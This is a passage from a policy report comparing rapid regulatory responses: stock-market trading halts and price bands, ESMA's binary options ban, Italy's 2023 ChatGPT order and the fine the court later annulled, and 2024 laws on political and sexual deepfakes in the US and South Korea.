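The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time on each occasion, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, and research by the World Federation of Exchanges also found that selling pressure eased afterwards. Both groups represent the businesses that run the halts. Their evidence also can't show what would have happened without a halt, because prices fell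 less on the days without one.

The halts worked less smoothly outside the stock exchanges. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where people trade futures on the same index, doesn't receive the automatic alert. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute late. Customers traded some 4,400 contracts during these delays across the four days. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began. The CME has since changed its rules so that futures resume trading five minutes before stocks, which gives traders some idea of where share prices should reopen.

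### Price bands for single stocks

The halts of June 2010 began only after a price had moved 10 per cent. In April 2013 the exchanges started replacing them with a system called limit up-limit down (LULD), which uses price bands to prevent trades at extreme prices. The LULD Plan sets the bands around a reference price, usually the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The bands extend 5 per cent above and below that price for most large companies, and 10 per cent for most smaller ones. Stocks worth $3 or less have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

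A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the reference price falls to $24, the band moves to between $22.80 and $25.20. The stock can still lose a lot of value over an hour, but it can't drop to a penny in a few seconds. When the best available price reaches the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there. In more than 90 per cent of cases, they do so within five seconds. If they don't clear the orders in 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes.

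The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange. These funds trade like stocks but own baskets of other securities, so buyers could not tell what many of them were worth. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to stop the whole market, but the bands produced 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, more than three halts each on average. The bands also held up the recovery, as 60 per cent of the halts came while prices were climbing back from their lows, according to Nadig (2015) in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*.

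Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. He had set orders to sell their funds if they fell 15 per cent, but the funds sold at a loss of about 30 per cent. Most prices had recovered by midday. The exchanges didn't put a remedy into effect until November 2017. A halted stock now can't resume trading anywhere until its listing exchange has held an auction to find a price. If the first attempt fails, the exchange extends the auction and accepts a wider range of prices.

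Some of the unnecessary halts came from a bad reference price. If nobody had traded a stock at the opening, the system used the prices that traders were quoting, which could be far from what anyone would pay. The exchanges switched to the previous day's price in such cases, and the number of pauses fell significantly. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the bands permanent, cites research by SEC economists that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the 2010 halts. It also cites a study that found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller stocks, though that study covered the period before the exchanges corrected the reference price.

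### Do traders rush to sell?

Traders who fear the market is about to close may hurry to sell and so push prices down to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In 1997, S&P 500 stocks fell by about 0.03 per cent a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and by 0.10 per cent a minute between the reopening and the early close. Almost every firm that SEC staff interviewed thought the second threshold had drawn prices down. But the fall came in bursts and slowed just before the threshold, and the staff would not draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon.

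In 2016 a panel advising the SEC recommended raising the US threshold from 7 per cent to 10, partly because of evidence from China. That January, Chinese exchanges had introduced market-wide halts, which were triggered by a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The exchanges abandoned them within a week. The panel thought that selling had intensified as the market neared the 7 per cent threshold.

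The MWCB Working Group found no such rush to sell ahead of a halt in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March but did not reach 7, and on the four days with halts it kept falling after trading resumed but never reached 13 per cent. This evidence is thin because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, too soon for a rush to build up, which leaves 18 March as the only gradual approach to the threshold. The American and Chinese cases are consistent if traders mainly fear being unable to trade for the rest of the day, since the 7 per cent halt in New York lasts only 15 minutes. The group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which would close the market for the day.

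### Dates and tests

In the table, enforcement means the first time a rule stopped trading.

| Date | 1987 crash | Flash crash | Fall of 9 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide publicity | 19 October 1987 | 6 May 2010 | 9 March 2020 |
| First official act | Late 1987 (presidential task force) | May 2010 (SEC meeting with exchanges) | 9:34 a.m. the same day (halt) |
| First binding measure | October 1988 (market-wide halts) | June 2010 (single-stock halts) | 9:34 a.m. the same day (halt) |
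| First enforcement | 27 October 1997 | June 2010 | 9:34 a.m. the same day (halt) |

A trading halt addresses the disorder that did the damage in 1987 and 2010, when markets stopped without a plan or traded at absurd prices. It doesn't address the cause of the fall, which may be outside any exchange's control, as the pandemic was.

The rules have lasted because the exchanges keep amending them. The SEC made the market-wide halts permanent in 2022. In May 2026 the exchanges filed a twenty-seventh amendment to the price-band plan, to cover the overnight trading that some of them intend to start. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes a temporary band of 20 per cent, which the exchanges would replace after studying overnight trading. The exchanges must also publish quarterly statistics and an annual assessment of the bands, a kind of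 routine review that the 1988 thresholds never got.

Exchanges used the market-wide halts on only five days between 1988 and March 2021, while price bands are triggered far more often. A halt harms people who need to trade while it lasts. One firm lost more than $1 million in 1997 because it could not close out an options position before the market closed early, and SEC staff thought losses could have been severe if more options had expired that day.

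### What an automatic trigger needs

Stock markets have a measure that everyone accepts, the S&P 500. Anyone can look it up, and it reflects so many trades that one person can't easily push it over a threshold. The working group decided against using a fund that tracks the index because a fund's price is easier to move. In December 2020, a burst of orders had sent the price of one such fund from about $365 to $378 and back in less than a second.

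The data also arrive continuously, without anyone having to volunteer them. But one company calculates the index. The working group called this a single point of failure and recommended an independent backup.

A halt is easy to reverse, so a false alarm does little harm. The exchanges got the threshold wrong in 1997, but traders lost only half an hour in the first halt. Many exchanges trade the same stocks, but they follow common rules and respond to one signal, and they rehearse this several times a year. The CME's halts came late because it was outside that arrangement.

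Proposals for automatic triggers in AI lack most of these advantages. No index measures the harm an AI system is doing, and public incident databases use different definitions of an incident. The companies hold much of the relevant data, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A chatbot pause is reversible, though people who rely on the chatbot would lose more than investors do in a 15-minute trading halt. But a pause doesn't recall a deepfake that has already spread. No single operator runs every AI system, so an order to one developer would not stop its competitors' models, or copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

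## Temporary bans: binary options in 2018 and ChatGPT in 2023

A regulator must judge the danger itself before suspending a product, and the suspension may last months, whereas a stock exchange's trading halt starts automatically and lasts minutes. In 2018 ESMA, the EU's markets authority, stopped brokers from selling binary options to ordinary customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks. Both regulators used existing powers. ESMA's ban began two years after its first public warning, while the Garante acted within ten days of a data leak.

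### Binary options and contracts for difference

A binary option pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as the euro rising against the dollar within five minutes, and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose a broker pays €180 on a winning €100 stake. If the euro is equally likely to rise or fall, the customer gains €80 half the time and loses €100 the other half, an average loss of €10 a bet. To break even, the customer must guess right nearly 56 per cent of the time. Each bet ends so quickly that a customer can place dozens in a day. Many brokers also took the other side of the bet, so they earned more when customers lost and had a reason to misreport prices.

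In a contract for difference (CFD), the customer and the broker exchange the difference between an asset's price when the contract opens and its price when it closes. The customer deposits only a fraction of the asset's value. At a ratio of 30 to 1, a €1,000 deposit controls €30,000 of currency, so a 1 per cent fall costs the customer €300 and a fall of about 3.3 per cent wipes out the deposit. Brokers often made customers accept that the contract price might differ from the market price, according to an ESMA document published by Consob, the Italian markets regulator.

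Studies by national regulators found that 74 to 89 per cent of retail customers typically lost money on CFDs, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000, according to RPC's *ESMA cracks down on the sale of binary options and CFDs* (2018). Heavy losses alone don't justify a ban, since people may gamble knowingly. ESMA also based its case on how hard the products were to understand, how aggressively brokers marketed them and the brokers' conflict of interest.

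### Article 40 and the three-month limit

ESMA's power comes from Article 40 of MiFIR, an EU regulation on financial markets that took effect in January 2018. ESMA can temporarily ban or restrict a product that raises a significant concern about investor protection or threatens the markets, but only if existing EU rules don't address the problem and national regulators have not dealt with it adequately. It must also check that the measure would not harm markets or investors out of proportion to its benefits, or encourage firms to exploit differences between national rules.

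National regulators had tried to deal with the problem. By July 2016, when ESMA first warned the public, Cyprus had fined or settled with eight brokers for about €2.07 million in total, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Warns Retail Investors of Cyprus-Based Forex and Binary Options Brokers*. But a Cypriot licence, like a crypto licence under MiCA, let a firm sell throughout the EU. ESMA announced in June 2017 that it was considering its own measures, and agreed on them on 27 March 2018. *EU markets watchdog clamps down on CFDs, 'binary' options* (Hussain, 2018) reported that the news pushed down the shares of British spread-betting firms.

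The ban on binary options began on 2 July 2018 and the limits on CFDs on 1 August, according to Mondaq. The limits capped leverage, the ratio of the position to the deposit, at levels ranging from 30 to 1 for major currencies down to 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. Brokers also had to close a customer's positions when the money in the account fell to half the required deposit, which in the example above would happen after a fall of about 1.7 per cent. Customers could no longer lose more than was in their account.

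Each measure lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it, leaving national regulators to decide whether to impose their own restrictions (JD Supra, 2018). When ESMA first renewed the ban on binary options, it drew on a survey of national regulators and exempted two kinds of option (*European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466*, 2018). The first kind could not lose the customer money. The second ran for at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus and left the broker with no stake in the outcome. Germany's regulator had received no complaints about an existing product of this second kind.

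Gersen hoped expiry dates would lead to this kind of revision, and Kysar doubted they would. But ESMA (2019) renewed the ban for the last time on the same terms as the previous renewal, so the later reviews changed little.

No EU regulator had adopted a permanent ban under MiFIR by September 2018, although Norway, outside the EU, had copied ESMA's measures. Most EU regulators adopted one over the following months. Britain's ban took effect in April 2019 and also covered the long-term options that ESMA had exempted. ESMA let its ban on binary options lapse at the start of July 2019 and its CFD limits a month later, because national rules had replaced them.

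The September review also contains the best early evidence of the ban's effects. National regulators had found few breaches and had licensed no new binary options firms since March. But slightly more customers had asked brokers to treat them as professionals, whom the ban did not protect, and some firms had begun selling other speculative products. Foreign brokers without an EU licence were approaching European customers, although the law lets them serve only customers who contact them first. ESMA didn't estimate how many people accepted, and nobody seems to have counted them since. The ban clearly drove licensed brokers out of the market, but customers' losses may have fallen less than licensed sales did.

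### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante opened an inquiry after reading about this in the press, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024). On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order without waiting for the other members to meet. Such an order lapses unless the full board ratifies it within 30 days, and the board did so on 8 April.

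The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a data protection authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante gave four grounds. OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, and seemed to have no legal basis for using the data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people. OpenAI said the service was for people over 13 but did not check users' ages.

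All four grounds for the order had existed since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and none was the leak itself. The leak mainly drew attention to problems the Garante could have examined earlier. The order therefore depended less on diagnosing the bug quickly, but the case for skipping a hearing was also weaker.

The Garante barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy and gave it 20 days to respond. The ban took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order, and the company blocked Italian users in response, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. After a video call on 5 April and two letters from OpenAI, the Garante set conditions for the company's return. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish an explanation of how it used personal data in training and give people in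 Italy a way to object to it. It also had to let them correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. The company had rewritten its privacy policy, added an opt-out from training and begun asking for users' dates of birth. To justify training, it relied on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that doesn't require consent. It was still researching how to correct false statements and offered a request form in the meantime. A child could get past the age check by entering a false birthday. The Garante had thus accepted partial remedies for two of its four complaints in return for a quick settlement.

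The two remaining conditions caused more trouble. OpenAI was supposed to agree on the content of a public information campaign with the Garante, but in May 2023 it ran newspaper notices and an interview without doing so, and the Garante objected strongly. In September OpenAI proposed that an outside company, Yoti, verify ages through identity documents or estimate them from selfies.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

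The Garante took another year and a half to complete its full investigation. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the leak to the Garante, training on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, explaining its practices poorly, lacking age checks and not running the agreed campaign. It also ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, using a power in Italian privacy law for the first time (Garante Privacy, 2024). OpenAI called the fine disproportionate.

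In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled the whole decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depended on which country's authority could act. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base, nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

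The Garante had sent Ireland its files on violations it thought were continuing and kept its files on those it thought were over. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It followed a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

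*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that the court may have left nobody able to punish such conduct. Ireland had no connection to the violations when they occurred, and the commentary doubts that it could acquire authority over them afterwards. If it could not, a company could escape a fine by opening an office in another member state before the decision. The court's rule prevents several authorities from claiming the same case, but that is little benefit if none can impose a penalty. The commentary suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

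The judgment concerned the fine, not the ban. The court noted that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures under Article 66 of the GDPR. Those measures can last no more than three months, the same limit that ESMA faced. To suspend ChatGPT again today, the Garante would probably have to use Article 66.

### What Italian users lost

Economists used the sudden ban to study how much software developers depended on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. A larger follow-up by the same team, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced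 developers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 per cent. It also found more use of tools such as virtual private networks, which let people in Italy keep using ChatGPT. Because some developers kept access this way, the estimate may understate the effect of losing ChatGPT. Developers could also switch to other AI coding tools, which the order did not cover. The studies found that the ban disrupted work at first, but their estimates of how much differ, and they don't show how it affected students, translators or small businesses.

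### Other Italian orders

On 2 February 2023, before its ChatGPT order, the Garante barred Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, from processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar ban against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. Unlike OpenAI, they offered no changes that could have ended the ban, and the Garante could not control downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models. In October 2025 it acted against Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images, whose operator was based in the British Virgin Islands.

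The Garante has also fined Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for violations involving personal data and minors, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. Other governments have blocked AI services more directly, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok in January 2026.

### Comparing the two powers

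ESMA's ban on binary options lasted a year, in four terms of three months, and the ChatGPT ban lasted 29 days. The Garante set no end date, so if OpenAI had refused to cooperate, the ban could have continued indefinitely without a required review. ESMA had to justify its ban again every three months, which better protects a company that can't or won't negotiate.

ESMA also needed much more evidence than the Garante before it acted. It had national studies of customers' losses and had asked the public for evidence, and it had to show that other rules and regulators had failed. The Garante had press reports, OpenAI's public statements and its own tests of ChatGPT's accuracy. These were enough to show that OpenAI published no adequate notice and did not check ages, but not how many people the service had harmed.

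As a company based abroad, OpenAI could have challenged the Garante's order in an Italian court within 60 days. ChatGPT was back a month before that deadline, so negotiating made more sense. Brokers could appeal against ESMA's ban to a special board and then to the EU courts, but a firm had to show that a market-wide ban concerned it individually, which is difficult.

The two bans differed most in how they ended. The Garante told OpenAI what to change, which gave the company a reason to make the changes quickly. ESMA gave brokers no such list at first because it objected to the product itself, though its exemptions later described the few versions it would accept. A list of conditions works well when the developer can fix the fault and wants access to the market, but it would not have helped with a product whose customers lose money by design.

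### Dates and tests

| Date | Binary options | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide publicity | No single event; ESMA's warning in July 2016 | About 20 March 2023 (data leak) |
| First official act | By July 2016 (Cypriot fines) | 30 March 2023 (order) |
| First binding measure | By July 2016 (Cypriot fines); 2 July 2018 (ban) | 30 March 2023 (order) |
| First enforcement | By July 2016 (Cypriot fines); no clear date for the ban | 30 March 2023 (the same order) |

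ESMA addressed the cause more directly than the Garante did. Its ban removed a bet that customers could expect to lose, and its leverage limits slowed the loss of deposits, though neither measure could stop unlicensed brokers abroad. The Garante won better information and an opt-out for people whose data OpenAI had used. It did not solve the problem of ChatGPT's false statements, and its first seven conditions were unrelated to the bug that prompted the inquiry.

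National regulators made ESMA's temporary measures permanent. In Italy, the temporary ban on ChatGPT had more lasting results than the slower fine, since OpenAI changed its service within a month but a court overturned the fine. The Garante has suspended AI services several times, whereas ESMA doesn't appear to have banned another product under Article 40.

Both measures also restricted people who had done nothing wrong. Some customers understood binary options and wanted to keep trading, and those who went to unlicensed brokers lost the protection of EU rules. In Italy, OpenAI could not reliably tell children from adults, so an order meant partly to protect children cut off adults too.

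## Political and sexual deepfakes in 2024: three fast responses compared

Like Italy's order against ChatGPT, three responses to deepfakes in 2024 built on existing laws or bills. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, applied a law from 1991 to cloned voices. California changed bills that its legislature was already considering, and South Korea widened an offence it had created in 2020. All three had binding rules in force within two months of a public outcry, but a judge blocked California's law after 15 days.

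### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. CNN reported the calls the next day, and the state's attorney general opened an investigation. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician to clone Biden's voice with AI.

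Seventeen days after the news broke, the FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act bars most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed to them. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC's chair had proposed it a week earlier, according to the law firm Cooley (2024).

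Interpreting the old act was quicker than writing a new rule because the FCC didn't have to create a duty. It issued a declaratory ruling, which settles a doubt about what existing law means and can skip the usual draft and public comments. The FCC had also already suggested the same reading in an inquiry it opened in November 2023, according to JD Supra.

A similar argument failed to save the American drone register of 2015, which imposed new requirements. The FCC stayed closer to its statute, and Goodwin's *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024) explains that the ruling clarified the act without expanding its prohibitions. Kramer's calls played a recording, so the ban on prerecorded voices probably covered them anyway. The ruling matters more for software that holds a live conversation in a synthetic voice, because a caller could argue that nothing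 was prerecorded.

A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. State attorneys general can also sue, and the FCC can fine callers more than $23,000 per call. But neither FCC penalty for Kramer's calls depended on the new ruling. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, because the calls falsely displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic party. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had agreed in August to pay $1 million for vouching for the false number.

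New Hampshire's prosecutors did worse. They tried Kramer in June 2025 on eleven counts of voter suppression and eleven of impersonating a candidate. Kramer testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. The jury acquitted him on every count, and he said afterwards that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

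The ruling also doesn't cover a lot of deception. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that calls in AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial-voice calls. Nobody needs consent to use AI to write text, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial* (2024). Campaigns and charities may make up to three artificial-voice calls to a home landline every 30 days without consent. The 1991 act controls how a message reaches people, so it doesn't cover a cloned voice in an online video.

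### California's two bills and the Harris parody

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two election deepfake bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839, on 17 September 2024, less than eight weeks after a parody of Kamala Harris went viral. Both bills predated the video. Legislators introduced AB 2655 in February, and AB 2839 passed the state Assembly on 22 May, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2839* (2024). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 July, cites the fake Biden calls as a reason for that bill. A narrower 2019 law already let candidates sue over deceptive footage of themselves in the 60 days before an election.

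Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody video about Kamala Harris on 26 July. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a deep state puppet. Kohls labelled the video as parody. Elon Musk reposted it, and it gained more than 100 million views. On 28 July, California governor Gavin Newsom wrote that such a video should be illegal and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

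Legislators then amended AB 2839 in ways that allowed it to cover Kohls's video. The July version exempted all satire, and its definition of an advertisement covered broadcasts, telephone calls, texts and print. The final text, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), also covers anything "distributed through the internet". It exempts satire only if the maker adds a notice saying the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". On a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The legislature also added an urgency clause, so the law took effect as soon as it was signed.

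AB 2839 bans knowingly distributing deceptive election material, with malice, in the 120 days before a California election. The ban covers material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that is likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who sees it can sue for damages.

AB 2655, due to take effect on 1 January 2025, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. It required them to give people a way to report election deepfakes, respond to reports within 36 hours and take down unlawful deepfakes within 72. Candidates, election officials and prosecutors could ask a court to enforce these requirements, according to the Governor of California (2024).

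### Kohls v. Bonta

Kohls sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, minutes after the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. On 2 October, five weeks before the election that had justified the urgency clause, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 while the case continued. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* quotes him calling the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". X, Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also sued, and in January 2025 the state agreed to put AB 2655 on hold too.

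On 5 August 2025 Mendez ruled against AB 2655 because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A state does this when it penalises a platform for leaving a user's video up. Section 230 also protects services that give users the technical means to restrict material, and Mendez held that it overrode the duty to provide a reporting tool. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects X and Rumble. Under the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), the state agreed not to enforce the law against any other platform unless an appeal court overturns the judgment.

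A Senate committee warned legislators that AB 2655 would "likely" face a Section 230 challenge, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), a brief for the platforms. The bill's first draft included a clause preserving platforms' rights under Section 230, but legislators deleted it in March 2024. Australia's 2019 law on violent video could punish platforms for slow removal because platforms there had no equivalent immunity.

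Mendez's 29 August ruling on AB 2839 rested on the First Amendment. The court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) first finds that the law treats speech differently according to its message, because it banned deepfakes that hurt a candidate but allowed ones that helped. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, meaning that the state must prove it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive way to act on it.

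Mendez accepted California's reason for the law, citing the fake Biden calls and research suggesting that deepfakes can change how people vote and whether they trust the result. But he found that the state had narrower options. It could have banned only lies about when and where to vote, let only harmed candidates sue, relied on defamation law, or paid for a public education campaign.

California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for officials to correct them. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, and Mendez thought the state had not shown that such methods would fail. The Community Notes evidence seems weak, since a note usually appears after many people have seen the post, but the state had the burden of proof.

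The satire notice also failed. It would have filled the whole screen in many of Kohls's videos, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". He found the law too vague to obey. For example, a fake video of a candidate promising open borders could hurt or help the candidate, depending on who is watching. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris parody was illegal.

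Romano's theory of hurried legislation explains only part of this. The label and the urgency clause came after the video, but the test of harm to a candidate's prospects and the right of any viewer to sue, which both contributed to the law's defeat, were already in the June text. The Senate committee had examined that text and thought it arguably narrow enough.

The AB 2839 injunction covers only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to share their work. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a later bill would limit who can sue and widen the exception for satire. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported that Bonta asked the federal appeals court in January 2026 to restore AB 2655. The appeal appears to be undecided.

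### South Korea's law on sexual deepfakes

In late August 2024 South Korean media reported that people were using Telegram group chats to make and share sexual deepfakes of women and girls they knew, including classmates. President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a crackdown on 27 August. The broadcasting and internet regulator held an urgent meeting the next day, according to China Daily (2024). Parliament passed a new law on 26 September, which took effect on 16 October.

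Sexual deepfakes were already harming women in South Korea before 2024. One woman told the Associated Press that she was still in treatment for trauma three years after someone sent her fake nude images of herself (*In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*). Parliament had made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes in 2020, after an earlier scandal over sexual exploitation on Telegram. But prosecutors had to prove that the maker meant to distribute them, and the maximum sentence was five years. Keeping or watching such images was legal if they showed adults.

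South Korea's 2024 law on sexually explicit deepfakes removed the need to prove intent to distribute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished*. It also raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years, according to Outlook India's *South Korea To Criminalise Watching Or Possessing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*. Buying, saving or watching them now carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, which CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos* put at $22,600.

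National police figures show a steep rise in cases, though much of it came before the law. Police recorded 156 cases in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, 297 of them in the first seven months. They recorded about 1,550 between November 2024 and October 2025. The number of suspects caught rose from 120 in 2023 to 682 in 2024. A special crackdown that began on 28 August 2024 caught 963 people in seven months, 669 of them teenagers.

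The number of victims who sought help from the government's support centre over faked or edited images rose from 423 in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024. Publicity encouraged people to report, so the rise doesn't establish that the crime became more common. Police caught hundreds of people, largely for conduct that was already illegal.

Two other changes probably helped as much as the longer sentences. Police say Telegram, which had long ignored them, began handing over suspects' details in October 2024. Parliament also passed a law, in effect since June 2025, that lets police investigate undercover when victims are adults, not just minors.

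### What each law prohibits

The FCC and South Korea set rules that people can apply without guessing how an audience will react, whereas California asked courts to predict an effect on voters. The FCC's ruling depends on the kind of voice and the listener's consent, whatever the message. In 2020, when political consultants challenged the 1991 act, the US Supreme Court struck down an exemption for calls collecting government debt because it favoured one subject, but left the general ban in place. South Korea's offence concerns sexual images of a real person made against that person's will, so the image itself is strong evidence of the crime.

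Legal basis matters too. The FCC's statute already allowed fines and private lawsuits, and South Korea's police already had an offence to charge. AB 2839 relied on private people to sue, and the judge thought this invited malicious suits that would frighten speakers. American legislators can also regulate sexual deepfakes more easily than political ones, and Congress did so in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

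### The 2026 midterms

Neither California law had much effect in the next national campaign. The state's promise not to enforce AB 2655 still applied, and officials could not enforce AB 2839 against the people who had challenged it.

Montana passed a law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements made with AI, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). In September 2026, about six weeks before the vote, Judge Susan Watters sided with a political action committee accused of breaking it, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The law focused on negative advertisements, and Mendez had objected to the same one-sidedness in California.

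The FCC's ruling still applied to campaign robocalls, but it couldn't cover online video. Shapanka points out in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no agreement among the states, so campaigns had to work with rules written for other problems.

### Dates and tests

| Date | New Hampshire robocalls | California | South Korea |
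|---|---|---|---|
| Wide publicity | 22 January 2024 | 26 July 2024 (Harris parody) | Late August 2024 |
| First official act | 22 January 2024 (state investigation) | 28 July 2024 (Newsom's promise) | 27 August 2024 (president's call for a crackdown) |
| First binding measure | 6 February 2024 (state order to the calling company); 8 February 2024 (FCC ruling) | 17 September 2024 (AB 2839) | Late August 2024 (arrests under the 2020 offence); 16 October 2024 (new offences) |
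| First enforcement | 6 February 2024 (the same state order) | None against Kohls | Late August 2024 (the same arrests) |

South Korea came closest to addressing the cause, since its law reaches both the people who make the images and the audience that encourages them. But most victims and perpetrators are teenagers, according to police quoted in Dawn's *South Korea to criminalise watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024), and children under 14 can't be prosecuted there. A seven-year maximum sentence will not do much to deter them. The FCC dealt with calls made without consent, which was only part of what Kramer did wrong. California's bills targeted deception, but the video that sped up their passage was a labelled parody.

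The FCC's interpretation is less secure than a statute like South Korea's, which remains in force. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that judges hearing private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 act. A court could therefore rule that the act doesn't cover AI voices, although the word "artificial" in the act makes that unlikely.

South Korea has used its law far more than the American authorities have used theirs. The FCC's $7 million in penalties over the New Hampshire calls show that an agency can punish such conduct, but not how useful the ruling was. AB 2839 was in force too briefly to show whether people would have sued under it.

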